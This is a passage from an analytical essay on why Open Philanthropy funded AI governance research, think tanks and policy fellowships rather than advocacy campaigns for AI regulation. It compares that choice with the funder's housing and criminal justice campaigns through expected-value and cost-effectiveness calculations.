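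Open Philanthropy's staff had some evidence on how likely that hostility was, because they had looked for sceptics that spring. They asked 35 AI researchers they didn't know well to talk, and 25 did. About three-quarters of those 25 were tenure-track academics or senior people at private labs. The staff met fewer strong sceptics than they had expected. Most of the researchers hadn't thought much about the risks, and most of those with a view seemed broadly supportive. A few prominent people whom the staff suspected were highly sceptical declined to talk.

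These conversations are weak evidence of how researchers would have reacted to a campaign, because the staff were asking about a plan to fund research, which researchers have good reason to like. Outsiders also can't check the summary, because the conversations were confidential. Karnofsky didn't test his fear, though it was a reasonable guess about a group he needed.

He was more open about his biggest reservation about AI, which had long been that early work might be futile because the technology was so far off and so little understood. He answered that philanthropy is good at supporting fields and institutions for a long time before they produce results, and that Open Philanthropy already took this approach to immigration and macroeconomic policy. The comparison suits immigration, but in macroeconomic policy Open Philanthropy was already funding the Fed Up campaign, so a long-term approach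 can't be the whole reason it avoided a campaign in AI.

A year later, Open Philanthropy was still looking for people who could work out what governments should do. Daniel Dewey, its programme officer for AI, described the strategy as field-building in a 2017 talk, *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* (Dewey, 2017). He said a funder can measure whether a field is growing and improving, but can't run several experiments on the long-term course of civilisation and keep the one that works. He knew how to start building the field of technical safety, because university machine learning departments already had people with the right skills. The study of how governments and companies should respond to AI had no equivalent departments. It needed people who combined knowledge of geopolitics, the history of technology and machine learning, and Dewey admitted that "we're not really sure how to build this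 field." He called the work so far scattered and experimental, though he said Open Philanthropy was in frequent contact with government groups, think tanks and companies.

### Doubt about which goals would help

Luke Muehlhauser, who came to lead Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance, gave the fullest public account of it in 2020, in *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*. He opened with a success story from nuclear policy. As the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations funded a task force that studied what might happen to the more than 27,000 Soviet nuclear weapons. Carnegie's president arranged for Ash Carter and his co-authors on the study to brief Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. Carter then helped draft the law that funded securing and dismantling the weapons. By 2013 the resulting programme had got rid of more than 7,600 warheads.

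Muehlhauser evidently believed that a foundation could change what governments do about a dangerous technology. But the foundations in his example did so by paying for expertise and bringing it to the right legislators, without a public campaign. He also warned readers not to infer that he thought arms control for AI was urgent.

Muehlhauser favored restraint because he couldn't say which policies would help. He used the term "intermediate goals" for policies worth pursuing now because they would make transformative AI more likely to go well. Tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce the risk of catastrophe, or increase it by giving an advantage to countries with lower safety standards and less interest in cooperation. Faster AI progress could make politics less zero-sum by growing economies, or it could leave too little time to develop safeguards. For these goals and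 many others, he did not know whether success would be good or bad. This "sign uncertainty", as he called it, often lowered a goal's expected value so much that Open Philanthropy didn't pursue it.

Muehlhauser presented the value of regulation as an open question, a milder position than Karnofsky's 2016 view that it would probably be useless or harmful. The worry about driving AI development to less careful countries reappeared in a new form. Muehlhauser did not mention the fear of angering AI researchers, although a post for a general audience might not have been the place to raise it.

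Muehlhauser wrote that he had no concrete list of intermediate goals because his expectations kept changing as he learned more. He had more often been unsure whether an action would do good or harm in AI governance than in some of Open Philanthropy's other work, including its grants for technical research. A few goals seemed clearly good. He wanted more work on methods for gaining high assurance in advanced AI systems, meaning strong grounds for believing that they will behave as intended, and he wanted more people to understand how hard such assurance is to get. He was willing to fund both "research and advocacy" in support of goals like these. So the organisation had no rule against advocacy on AI, but there were very few goals it was prepared to advocate.

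Muehlhauser wrote more frankly in *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* (2021), which was for readers who already knew effective altruism and gave his own views, not necessarily his employer's. He reported that since about 2015 Open Philanthropy had struggled to find enough good AI governance grants to spend money as fast as it wanted, and he identified three bottlenecks.

One constraint was a shortage of people. He estimated that only a few thousand people in the world considered themselves mainly longtermists, and few of them had the skills for policy work. Most of the AI governance money had gone to people who, as far as he knew, did not share that outlook. Another constraint was a lack of knowledge, since nobody could reliably tell which intermediate goals were worth funding, or even better than doing nothing. The last was that research to fill this gap was hard to design, because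 scholars who aren't thinking about the very long run often approach a question from a different angle. It was hard to define a project that they could do and that would still help.

Each bottleneck made the others worse. If Muehlhauser had known which goals to pursue, he could have funded anyone good at pursuing them, whatever they believed about the distant future. The criminal justice programme could do this because groups on the left and the right both wanted fewer people in prison. Without such a goal, Muehlhauser needed people who shared his reasons, and he could find hardly any.

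He had spent hundreds of hours discussing possible goals with other experienced people in the field. They disagreed about whether faster or slower progress in AI would be safer, and about how a catastrophe would most likely happen. He thought there might be less consensus than a few years earlier. He didn't need everyone to agree before he spent money, but he took the disagreement as a sign that the questions were hard to settle. Agreement had also been harder to reach than in Open Philanthropy's work on pandemics, which was longtermist too, so a concern for the long run does not by itself prevent a funder from setting goals.

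These admissions raise doubts about the strategy Open Philanthropy adopted in 2016, when it expected research to show which policies were worth supporting. Muehlhauser now wrote that several people, himself included, had spent years on such research without clearly making much progress. He still hoped for a breakthrough. But a funder that waits for clarity also needs to consider how long to wait, and whether it might learn more by trying something, as Open Philanthropy had in criminal justice.

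Muehlhauser advised individuals to prepare for an "AI crunch time", a period of years in which people would make the decisions that mattered most. He guessed that if it came before 2100, it would most likely begin between 2025 and 2060. People who had already earned the trust of colleagues in government or at a leading company would be able to act once it became clear what to do. Teles and Schmitt had recommended something similar for policy in general, but they assumed that reformers would already know what they wanted.

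### What the grants paid for

The largest recipient was the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University in Washington. Open Philanthropy announced $55 million over five years to launch it in January 2019 (*Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*). Its first director, Jason Matheny, had run the US intelligence agencies' research organisation. Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, became CSET's director of strategy.

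The staff expected more frequent demands for government action if AI kept improving quickly. They couldn't foresee which action would be right, so they wanted officials to have good advisers by then. CSET planned to track other countries' technology, brief policymakers on practical options, and train people for government jobs.

The advice was supposed to be non-partisan, but Open Philanthropy had its own view of which risks officials should take seriously. Its staff agreed with Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the navy, that national security officials were too concerned with technological superiority, which does nothing to prevent accidents and can contribute to an arms race. They thought officials who took these dangers seriously could be especially important in reducing them. They chose Matheny partly because he was unusually attentive to the risks of new technology. They had already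 paid for outreach about Danzig's report on those risks.

The staff also repeated Karnofsky's earlier worry, in almost the same terms, that heavy government involvement in AI, "especially regulation", could be premature and perhaps harmful. They worried that CSET might prompt such involvement by drawing attention to AI and security, and they relied on CSET to share their caution and choose its words carefully.

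Open Philanthropy gave CSET another $8 million in January 2021 and $38.9 million over three years that August. CSET put the August grant at $42 million and its total funding at more than $100 million. By either count, the think tank received more than Open Philanthropy's housing, immigration and monetary policy programmes combined. CSET also covers other technologies, but its initial focus was AI.

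The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which began at Oxford University, does research and trains researchers. In May 2020 Open Philanthropy recommended a $450,000 grant to GovAI to bring in two senior researchers and a more junior one. A committee set the amount by combining its members' judgments, and the grant page gives little of their reasoning. In December 2021 Open Philanthropy followed with $2.5 million over two years for research and to prepare newcomers to the field. In 2022 it gave Rethink Priorities, a research group with roots in effective altruism, $2.7 million over two years to expand its AI governance work.

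Other grants brought Open Philanthropy closer to legislators. In July 2018 it recommended $400,000 over two years for AI policy seminars at the Wilson Center, a non-partisan forum in Washington. According to Muehlhauser, the seminars were for congressional and executive branch staff and some members of Congress. Good Ventures' *Wilson Center — AI Policy Seminar Series (February 2020)* records a renewal of $368,440, and its *Wilson Center — AI Policy Seminar Series (June 2020)* records a further $496,540.

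The Wilson Center then moved from seminars to training. It received $291,214 for a pilot, according to Longterm Wiki's *Wilson Center — AI Policy Training Program*. Good Ventures' *Wilson Center — AI Policy Training Program (2022)* lists a further grant in January 2022 of $2 million over two years, for a programme aimed at congressional staff and other policymakers. The purpose of this last grant was to give policymakers better access to technical knowledge about AI. The five grants total about $3.6 million.

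In February 2020 the staff hoped that the seminars would "raise the salience of AI policy" in Washington. Four years earlier, Karnofsky had feared that more attention to AI would lead to bad rules. The staff probably distinguished between attention from legislative aides who had sat through several hours of seminars and attention from newspaper readers who had seen a picture of a killer robot. Open Philanthropy may instead have become less worried about attention in general, but the 2019 grant to CSET suggests that it was still worried.

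Open Philanthropy also paid for people to work in policy jobs. Good Ventures' *Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship (2022)* records $2.9 million in January 2022 for training, mentoring and full-time placements in AI or biosecurity policy. Of the fifteen fellows Open Philanthropy listed, ten went to think tanks and similar groups, and five went into government: to a senator's office, a Senate subcommittee, the Defense Department, the health department, and the agency that protects the country's computer networks. Several had placements in biosecurity, so part of the money was not for AI. Applicants for the following year could expect six or twelve months in Washington, according to Open Philanthropy's *Technology Policy Fellowship*. The organisation has since closed the programme. In December 2021, Open Philanthropy separately granted $246,564 for a fellowship on AI and cybersecurity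 policy at Georgetown.

The grant closest to policy advocacy went to WestExec, a Washington consulting firm. Open Philanthropy's *WestExec — Report on Assurance in Machine Learning Systems* describes a $540,000 contract, first awarded in February 2020, to write and distribute a report on how the Defense Department tests AI systems based on deep learning. The report was to cover policy, process and funding, so it would recommend changes at a particular department.

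Muehlhauser had named assurance as one of the few goals he was confident about. This contract supports his account of why Open Philanthropy avoided other goals, because it shows that when staff knew what they wanted from government, they paid someone to argue for it. The request was also unusually safe, since better testing of the military's own systems puts no burden on private researchers and gives nobody a reason to move abroad. Even so, Open Philanthropy only commissioned a report, whereas in criminal justice, where it was also sure of its goal, it had paid for organisers and ballot measures as well.

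### Searching the grants for a campaign

Muehlhauser's 2020 post ends with a list of every grant Open Philanthropy had made at least partly for AI governance. Open Philanthropy counted 37 from 2015 to 2020, 17 of them in the final year. By its rough guess, 22 of the 37 went almost entirely to AI governance. In another 11, AI governance was less than 35% of what the grantee did with the money.

The recipients are mostly universities, think tanks and research institutes. Others include the World Economic Forum, the careers advice service 80,000 Hours, students on scholarships, and OpenAI, then a non-profit research lab. No grant on the list is for lobbying on a bill, and no recipient resembles California YIMBY or Fed Up.

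Two of the recipients could raise doubts because they do more than research. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, funded in 2016, is a digital rights group that lobbies and goes to court. The Future of Life Institute, funded four times, described itself in 2015 as doing both research and outreach. But a group that campaigns can also take money for research, as the institute did when Open Philanthropy contributed to its grant competition. Open Philanthropy counted less than 35% of each of its grants to the institute as AI governance funding.

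Grants from autumn 2021 show the difference between AI and the other programmes. According to Good Ventures' *Grants Database*, Open Philanthropy's AI grants that November included $8.8 million for Redwood Research, a technical safety group, and $1.5 million for research at Stanford. In the same month, the Texas Organizing Project received $400,000 for work on criminal justice, and the Sightline Institute received $500,000 for housing reform in Washington and Oregon. Good Ventures listed an October grant to Forward Justice as "Criminal Justice Reform Advocacy and Organizing", while the AI grants that autumn had titles such as "AI Alignment Research" and "AI Index".

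The closest Open Philanthropy came to an exception was a November 2022 grant to the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit. When Open Philanthropy gave the group $4 million the next year, it described the group's work as "research, field-building, and advocacy", so some of the 2022 money may have supported advocacy. Even if all of it did, the grant would show only that Open Philanthropy's practice began to change a few weeks before 2023.

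### How far Open Philanthropy held back

Before 2023, Open Philanthropy was already funding AI policy work with the federal government on a large scale. Its grants helped to brief congressional staff, place fellows in federal offices, advise the Defense Department and build a think tank for national security officials, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which received $100 million.

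Open Philanthropy avoided choosing a rule for AI and paying people to get it adopted. It also paid for no public campaign, and its staff worried about publicity even when they were funding a think tank. "Reticence" is a fair word for this reluctance to ask for particular laws and to stir up the public, but not for the programme as a whole.

Advising and campaigning overlap. Think tanks recommend policies, and Muehlhauser praised CSET's work on the supply of computer chips, which set out options for governments. A fellow in a senator's office may do more to shape a bill than a large protest. Critics could reasonably say that Open Philanthropy was influencing AI policy all along, only less visibly than it influenced housing policy. But California YIMBY existed to get laws passed, and Open Philanthropy could judge it by whether they passed, whereas CSET could succeed by its funder's standards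 if officials were better informed, whatever they then decided. This suits a funder who expects important decisions but doesn't know what they should be.

### What the record shows about motives

Open Philanthropy explained at the time why it was holding back on AI policy advocacy. Its staff called regulation premature in 2015, before the organisation had an AI programme to defend, and said much the same when they launched CSET four years later. For seven years, its grants on the subject went almost entirely to researchers and trainers, which would have made little sense if it had secretly wanted regulation.

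In the passages that explain why Open Philanthropy wasn't pursuing regulation, Karnofsky and Muehlhauser both wrote about what would happen if government acted. Karnofsky also feared that early work might be futile, and Muehlhauser acknowledged that he was often unsure whether a goal was achievable, but none of the statements gives an unresponsive government as the main reason.

The published reasons still need some discounting, because Open Philanthropy wrote them with an audience in mind. Karnofsky listed his 2016 blog posts as part of a communications strategy, and said he hoped to interest people in the risks without making AI seem more threatening than beneficial. He needed the goodwill of AI researchers and believed that many of them would resent talk of regulation, so he had good reason to speak against regulation in public even if his private view was more divided. He may well have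 meant what he wrote, but the post alone can't establish that. Nor can the grants, since a wish to keep researchers friendly would have led to much the same grants.

The organisation's advisers may have mattered too. Dewey mentioned technical advisers at OpenAI and DeepMind, two of the companies that regulation would have affected most. OpenAI was also a grantee, in what Dewey called an active partnership. People who build AI might honestly think that early rules would do harm, but they would also have an interest in thinking so. The published documents don't show whether these advisers decided the question.

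Limited staff time may also explain why Open Philanthropy held back on AI policy advocacy. In 2016 Karnofsky saw few AI grants that were ready to make and expected that finding more would take a lot of senior staff time, which was scarcer than money. Four years later Muehlhauser wrote that spending on AI governance varied with how much time his colleagues could give it. Open Philanthropy could give $55 million to a think tank with an experienced director after a single investigation, but to fund a campaign for a new kind of law, it would have had to find the campaigners and decide what they should ask for.

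The record is also incomplete. When Open Philanthropy described the WestExec contract, it noted that it doesn't usually publish pages for contractor agreements, so other commissioned work may be missing. The grant list also includes only proposals that Open Philanthropy accepted. In California, housing advocates were already campaigning before Open Philanthropy helped them build a statewide group. If no comparable group was asking for money to campaign on AI, the absence of such grants is as much evidence of a shortage of campaigners as of the funder's reluctance. Muehlhauser's complaint that he couldn't find enough good grants is consistent with both.

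## Expected-value estimates and doubt about whether a policy helps

Muehlhauser argued against most AI policy goals partly because a chance of harm lowers a goal's expected value. Open Philanthropy has published a good deal about how its staff estimated expected value for housing, prisons and health, but very little about how they did so for AI. The domestic estimates still help to show how much doubt about a policy's benefits Open Philanthropy would accept when making a grant.

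### How a funder values a campaign

A grant for advocacy buys a better chance that a policy passes. Its value per dollar is:

(benefit if the policy passes × increase in the chance of passage because of the grant) ÷ cost of the grant

Suppose a bill would be worth $10 billion to the public, and a $1 million grant would raise its chance of passing from 30% to 32%. The funder can count only the extra two percentage points, which have an expected value of $200 million, or $200 per dollar granted. That increase is the hardest part to estimate, because nobody can observe the same legislature with and without the grant.

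*Guide to Back-of-the-Envelope Calculations for Global Health and Wellbeing* (Hickman, 2025) describes how Open Philanthropy's staff estimated a grant's expected benefit per dollar. They multiplied the benefit per year by the number of years it would last and by the chance of success, then divided by the cost. The number of years matters because a later government may repeal a law, or the law might soon have passed without the grant. By default, staff assumed that a grant brought a lasting benefit forward by five years. If other funders had also contributed, staff credited Open Philanthropy with only part of the benefit.

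Open Philanthropy's *How We Use Back-of-the-Envelope Calculations in Our Grantmaking* (2025) describes a grant for a cheaper way to test paint for lead, whose estimated value relied on many guesses. Staff guessed that the method had a 50% chance of becoming an accepted standard, that countries with 20% of the lead problem would then adopt it, and that its developers would deserve 10% of the credit. They estimated about $6,500 of benefit for each dollar, above the roughly $2,000 they required. They noted that the grant would still pass if any one guess were at the pessimistic end of its range. But if just those three guesses were all at their pessimistic values of 40%, 10% and 5%, the return would fall to about $1,300.

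Hickman reported that staff had reviewed about 1,000 of their predictions, and that events they had rated about 40% likely happened about 35% of the time. That is a good record, but the case for an advocacy grant may depend on raising a law's chance of passing by a percentage point or less, and no funder makes enough grants to check estimates that precise.

Hickman's simplified formula also has no separate term for harm, so staff account for a harmful outcome only if they think to enter it as a negative benefit.

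### The cost-effectiveness bar

Open Philanthropy states returns as multiples. A grant scores 1x if it does as much good as giving the same amount of money to people who earn $50,000 a year, roughly the American average. A $1 million campaign that saves the government $100 million scores 100x.

An extra dollar helps a poor person more than a rich one. Open Philanthropy's staff assume that the same percentage rise in income is worth the same to everyone. They value a rise at $50,000 × ln(new income ÷ old income), where ln is the natural logarithm, so an extra $5 for someone living on $500 a year counts as much as an extra $500 for someone living on $50,000.

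The original 100x bar came from comparing gains to Americans with gains to recipients of GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to extremely poor people, whose incomes averaged about $290 a year. In July 2019, Open Philanthropy staff calculated in *GiveWell's Top Charities Are (Increasingly) Hard to Beat* that $34,000 could double one American's income for a year or, after overheads, the incomes of about 106 GiveDirectly recipients. GiveDirectly could also absorb very large sums for years to come. A campaign that mainly helped Americans therefore had to return at least $100 for each dollar to do as much good as giving the money to GiveDirectly.

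By 2019 that standard looked too low. In 2015 GiveWell recommended three charities that it thought were better than cash transfers, with room for about $145 million more in funding. By the end of 2018 it recommended seven, with room for $290 million, and estimated that they did roughly 5 to 15 times as much good per dollar as cash. This put them at 500x to 1,500x, which Open Philanthropy rounded to 1,000x. Its bar rose because it had found better uses for the money, so a housing or prison campaign could now fall short even if it was as effective as before.

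Few of the domestic grants cleared the new bar. Staff found rough estimates for 33 of the largest grants in US policy and scientific research, totaling $73 million. All 33 reached 100x, as expected, since staff had used that bar to choose them. Only eight, worth about $32 million, reached 1,000x, and more than half of that money went to a single science project, Target Malaria. Staff also thought the estimates were probably too high, because the person recommending a grant usually made the estimate, and often ignored factors such as how much less extra money helps a group that already has plenty.

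Open Philanthropy kept making these grants anyway. One reason it gave was that one or two great successes could justify the whole portfolio. Its staff also wanted to learn to use different philanthropic tools, and to work in some fields where they could see results fairly soon. They considered about $100 million a reasonable amount to spend on this experiment in US policy. Open Philanthropy said in 2021 that the higher bar had contributed to its decision to leave criminal justice, but for several years before that, a programme could fall below the bar and still be funded.

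The bar has moved several times since. In 2021 Open Philanthropy doubled the value it placed on a year of healthy life, from $50,000 to $100,000, so a 1,000x grant could spend $100 to save such a year instead of $50. The bar rose to roughly 2,100x in 2023, according to Coefficient Giving, partly because Good Ventures had less money and staff had found better grants. It returned to about 1,000x in July 2026, according to Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026).

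None of these figures applied to AI. In *A personal take on longtermist AI governance*, Muehlhauser wrote that longtermist grants had a different threshold, which staff were still working out in 2021, so an outsider can't check whether a campaign for AI regulation would have met it.

### A housing estimate, step by step

Open Philanthropy's *California YIMBY — General Support (2019)* puts the value of each new home in coastal California in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars. If the figure is $200,000, the $2 million grant would have to produce 1,000 extra homes, or about 1% of what the state permitted in a year, for the benefit to be 100 times the size of the grant. A benefit of 1,000 times would require 10,000 extra homes.

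The same calculation can be applied to a single reform. If a reform would add a million homes, it is worth $200 billion. The $2 million grant would reach 100x by raising the chance of that reform by a tenth of a percentage point, and 1,000x by raising it by a full point. The staff didn't publish an estimate of how much the grant would raise the chance, only their view that a very small increase would be enough. That is easy to accept for 100x, but 1,000x is possible but much less obvious, because the grant would have to raise the chance of a very large reform by a full percentage point.

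The value of a home is itself an estimate. About a third of it comes from lower rents, which leave more money with tenants. The staff assumed that tenants have a third to a half of their landlords' income. The rest comes from higher pay for people who can move to, or stay in, places with better jobs. The staff called it a "strong assumption" that the higher pay is real and that economists can measure it. If there were no gain in pay, each home would be worth about a third as much and the grant would need to produce three times as many. That would be a serious mistake, but the grant would still do some good.

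### Sempere's estimate for criminal justice reform

Nuño Sempere's *A Critical Review of Open Philanthropy's Bet On Criminal Justice Reform* (2022) quotes the formula Open Philanthropy had used for criminal justice grants. Staff valued each year of prison averted at $50,000, the same value they then gave a year of healthy life, and each year of jail averted at $100,000. They could therefore pay up to $500 to avert a year in prison at a 100x return, or up to $50 at 1,000x, before adjusting for the chance that a reform failed or would have happened anyway.

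In a 2020 interview that Sempere quotes, Cockburn estimated, with a lot of guessing, that the programme's cost-effectiveness was around 250x, compared with about 1,000x for GiveWell's charities. On that estimate, averting a year in prison cost about $200. Cockburn thought the programme's true figure was closer to 1,000x, partly because the moment was unusually good for reform and partly because a year of freedom from jail might be worth $250,000.

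Sempere made his own estimate of the cost of changing the whole system. He gave a range for each input and had a computer combine the ranges. He measured the benefit in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year in good health.

| Input | Sempere's range |
|---|---|
| People in prison or jail | 1.5 million to 2.5 million |
| Reduction in that number | 25% to 75% |
| Harm of a year inside | 0.2 to 6 QALYs |
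| Years by which the campaign brings reform forward | 5 to 50 |
| Chance of success | 1% to 10% |
| Share of the credit | 50% to 100% |
| Cost | $2 billion to $20 billion |

With mid-range values, the model starts with 2 million incarcerated people, halves that number, and counts one QALY for each year of freedom. If the campaign brings the change forward by 16 years, the total gain is 16 million QALYs. Multiplying that by a 3% chance of success and a 70% share of the credit leaves 336,000. At a cost of $6 billion, each QALY costs about $18,000.

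Sempere's full model gave a 50% chance that the cost was below about $19,000 per QALY, and a 90% range from $1,300 to about $290,000. He first reported an average of $76,000, but commenters pointed out that he shouldn't have averaged the possible costs per QALY. If a $100 project is equally likely to produce 1 QALY or 99, the average of the two possible costs per QALY is about $50, but a donor who paid for many such projects would spend only $2 per QALY. Sempere accepted the point and added a better figure, the average cost divided by the average benefit, which was $8,160.

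On the same basis, he estimated a cost of $690 per QALY for GiveDirectly, which gives cash, and $245 for the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bednets. Reforming the whole system thus looked about 12 times as expensive per QALY as giving cash and 33 times as expensive as distributing bednets. Sempere also modelled a narrower campaign to close Rikers, New York City's large jail complex, with a 7% to 50% chance of success and a cost of $5 million to $15 million. The corrected estimate was $837 per QALY, far better than reforming the whole system but a little worse than giving cash. If each healthy year is valued at $50,000, that is a return of about 60x, so on Sempere's figures even this campaign would have missed the old 100x bar.

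Sempere considered his inputs generous to reform, and some of them were. His range for the nationwide cut starts at 25%, which Cockburn's team considered a very good result for a single state. But his cost range of $2 billion to $20 billion looks high. In its strategy for the field, Open Philanthropy guessed that private funders together spent about $250 million a year on reducing adult incarceration, so his range would cover 8 to 80 years of their spending. His 1% to 10% chance of success seems low after that much spending, given how many states had already passed reforms.

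He also left out the public money that smaller prisons would save and the crimes that released prisoners might commit, and he called these omissions among the weakest parts of the model. In an appendix, he estimated the savings at $14,000 to $70,000 a year for each prisoner. The top of that range is more than the $50,000 that Open Philanthropy assigned to a year of freedom. Corrections like these could plausibly make reform look several times better, or worse if crime rose, but it would take a much larger one to make reform competitive with bednets.

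In its reply to Sempere, Open Philanthropy mainly discussed its own decisions and said little about the inputs to his estimate. Sempere had been suspicious of a jump in grants in 2019, just after the bar for funding rose. The staff answered that the programme had spent about $25 million a year from 2017 to 2021, and that their website recorded several years of payments at once. They defended leaving slowly by saying that some groups had turned down larger grants for fear that the funder would lose interest. They also said they had learned a lot about funding advocacy from working with Cockburn and expected to use it in other fields.

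Open Philanthropy kept a programme going for years, partly to learn from it, although its own head estimated the return at a quarter of what was available elsewhere. A policy grant evidently didn't need to have the highest estimated return. If AI advocacy was different, the most likely reason is that it could do harm, a possibility that none of these estimates for housing or prisons makes much allowance for.

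### How the chance of harm changes the sum

In a footnote to his 2020 post for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser illustrated the effect with a hypothetical $1 million grant. In the simple version, the grant has a 60% chance of achieving nothing and a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit. Its expected value is 40 units, so each expected unit costs $25,000.

He then supposed that the same grant had a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm, a 40% chance of doing 100 units of good, and a 40% chance of doing nothing. Although success is still twice as likely as harm, the expected value is only 20 units, at $50,000 each. He argued that hits-based giving can tolerate more failures that do nothing than failures that do harm.

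Muehlhauser kept the chance of benefit at 40% and added a chance of harm. Another approach keeps the chance of changing policy at 40% and splits that 40% between benefit and harm. The last three rows below, which are invented for illustration, use the same $1 million grant and assume that harm and benefit would be equally large.

| Case | Chance of benefit | Chance of harm | Expected units | Cost per unit |
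|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muehlhauser, no harm | 40% | 0% | 40 | $25,000 |
| Muehlhauser, some harm | 40% | 20% | 20 | $50,000 |
| Illustration | 30% | 10% | 20 | $50,000 |
| Illustration | 22% | 18% | 4 | $250,000 |
| Illustration | 20% | 20% | 0 | No amount buys a gain |

The value falls slowly at first. If 30 points of the chance are for a policy that helps and 10 are for one that hurts, a policy that passes is three times as likely to help as to hurt, and the grant keeps half its original value. The grant loses nine-tenths of its value only when the split narrows to 22 points for helping and 18 for hurting.

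If *p* is the chance that a grant changes policy, *V* the size of the effect and *q* the chance that the effect is good, the grant's expected value is *p* × *V* × (2*q* − 1). The factor (2*q* − 1) is a half when *q* is 75%, a fifth when it is 60%, and a tenth when it is 55%.

### When the stakes are much larger

A discount of half, or even nine-tenths, need not matter much if far more is at stake. Suppose a campaign for an AI law and one for a housing law cost the same and are equally likely to succeed, but the AI law matters 1,000 times as much. If the AI law has a 75% chance of doing good and a 25% chance of doing equal harm, the campaign for it is still worth 500 times as much as the housing campaign. It would be worth less only if the AI law's chance of doing good were below 50.05%. Even if the AI campaign were 100 times less likely to succeed, it would still be worth more as long as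 that chance was above 55%.

The 1,000 is invented, but Karnofsky did think the stakes were much higher in AI than in any US policy field. So ordinary doubt about whether regulation would help, without some further belief, doesn't explain why Open Philanthropy paid for campaigns on housing and not on AI.

In 2016, Karnofsky thought early regulation would probably be useless or counterproductive. If a policy is expected to do more harm than good, its expected value is negative, and larger stakes make it more negative. His restraint follows from that view, and so does his willingness to fund arguments against regulation. Muehlhauser's position in 2020 was harder to defend this way, since he said only that he didn't know whether tighter rules would help or hurt. He gave reasons for both possibilities but published no odds, and a person can see good arguments on both sides without thinking the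 chances are even.

Restraint would also make sense if a bad AI law would do much more harm than a good one would do good. If the harm were three times as large as the benefit, a 30% chance of benefit and a 10% chance of harm would cancel out exactly. Karnofsky feared that talk of regulation would turn AI researchers against safety work. The harm from that could be disproportionate, because it might last for decades and might follow even from a failed campaign. But high stakes are also a reason to fear failing to regulate, which could do permanent harm, whereas a legislature can amend or repeal a clumsy law, though often with difficulty.

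Housing may also be the wrong comparison, because Open Philanthropy had set aside money for longtermist work, so an AI campaign competed mainly with other grants where the stakes were just as enormous. Muehlhauser had encountered sign uncertainty less often in technical AI safety research. If research and advocacy had looked equally promising per dollar before allowing for harm, halving the estimate for advocacy would have been enough to favor research.

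This is a better defence of restraint, but it depends on what else the money could do. Good grants in AI governance were scarce, so the alternative to funding a doubtful campaign was often to fund work in another field or save the money. In his 2021 post, Muehlhauser wrote that if a grant fell below the threshold, the organisation would rather fund a better one, perhaps in another area, or keep the money for later.

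### What waiting is worth

A funder who waits may find out whether a policy is good before paying for it. Suppose, again for illustration, that a law has a 60% chance of doing 100 units of good and a 40% chance of doing 100 units of harm, and that a campaign is certain to get it passed. Funding the campaign at once has an expected value of 60 − 40, or 20 units. If the funder can first learn from research whether the law would do good or harm, it can fund the campaign only in the good case, and the expected value rises to 60 units.

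The opportunity to pass the law may disappear during a delay. In this example, waiting is better only if the opportunity has more than a one in three chance of lasting. The research may also fail to settle the question. If it has only a one in four chance of succeeding, and the funder otherwise acts on the original odds, waiting is worth 30 units before allowing for the risk of losing the opportunity. Waiting is then better only if the opportunity has more than a two in three chance of lasting.

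Years of research had brought Muehlhauser little clarity, which suggests that further research was unlikely to settle the question. But he also expected that watching events would gradually make clear which scenarios were most likely. So waiting has some value even if the research fails, especially for people who use the time to earn credibility, as he advised.

Open Philanthropy began making criminal justice grants before its researcher David Roodman reviewed the evidence on whether prisons reduce crime. Open Philanthropy's *Reasonable Doubt* acknowledged that this might seem strange, but argued that it can be "boundedly rational", meaning sensible for people with limited information, to act while gathering more. Roodman concluded that at typical levels of sentencing in the United States, locking up fewer people probably has about zero net effect on crime outside prison, though he called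 the estimate uncertain. Sempere gave the estimate little weight in judging a large reform, because it was based on small changes and short periods, and much lighter sentences might make crime more attractive in the long run.

So Open Philanthropy was willing to push for shorter sentences while its own researcher was still checking whether they were safe. It could also have paid for a small AI campaign to see what happened, but it would have learned less. Crime figures come out every year, and if crime had risen, the funder could have stopped paying and states could have lengthened sentences again. An AI campaign would have shown whether legislators listened and whether researchers took offence, but little about whether the law made transformative AI safer, because the technology didn't exist yet.

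That information would still have been useful, since Karnofsky's fear about researchers was largely untested. But if he was right, testing it would have caused the harm he feared. In 2016 he thought that existing systems posed little danger and that a few years without rules would do little harm, so he could avoid that risk by waiting. Waiting became riskier with each year of faster progress in AI, while the research that was supposed to justify the delay had settled very little.

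## Studies of what the four programmes achieved

Open Philanthropy's staff had to guess a campaign's value before it began. Some of the campaigns they paid for are now more than ten years old, so researchers can now check their results. For a grant to have done good, policy must have changed, the grantee must have helped to change it, and the change must have left people better off. A grantee can claim credit for a law that would have passed anyway, or win a law that nobody uses.

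The grantee's contribution is hard to measure even years later. A researcher can compare districts where a city allowed apartments with districts where it didn't, but has no similar comparison for a statewide campaign. Much of the evidence comes from the funder and its grantees, who both have an interest in the answer.

### Housing

California passed more than 100 housing laws between 2016 and 2023, according to *California has passed more than 100 housing laws since 2016* (2023), an opinion article in the Los Angeles Times. SB 9, from 2021, lets owners turn a single-family home into a duplex. AB 2011, from 2022, makes it easier to replace office parks and strip malls with apartments, and SB 4 lets churches build affordable housing on their land. The legislature went further in 2025 with AB 130, which exempted many projects in built-up areas from the state's environmental review. *California's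 2026 Housing Laws* (2025), a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight, called the exemption "powerful". SB 79, which the governor signed in October 2025, allows denser housing near major transit stops.

The earlier laws did not visibly raise the total number of homes. California's cities and counties kept permitting just over 100,000 homes a year, while state officials said the state needed 180,000. Garry's List, a California advocacy site, put the 2024 figure at about 102,000, about 10,000 fewer than in 2023. Economists mostly blamed that drop on mortgage rates and building costs, so the laws may have prevented a larger one.

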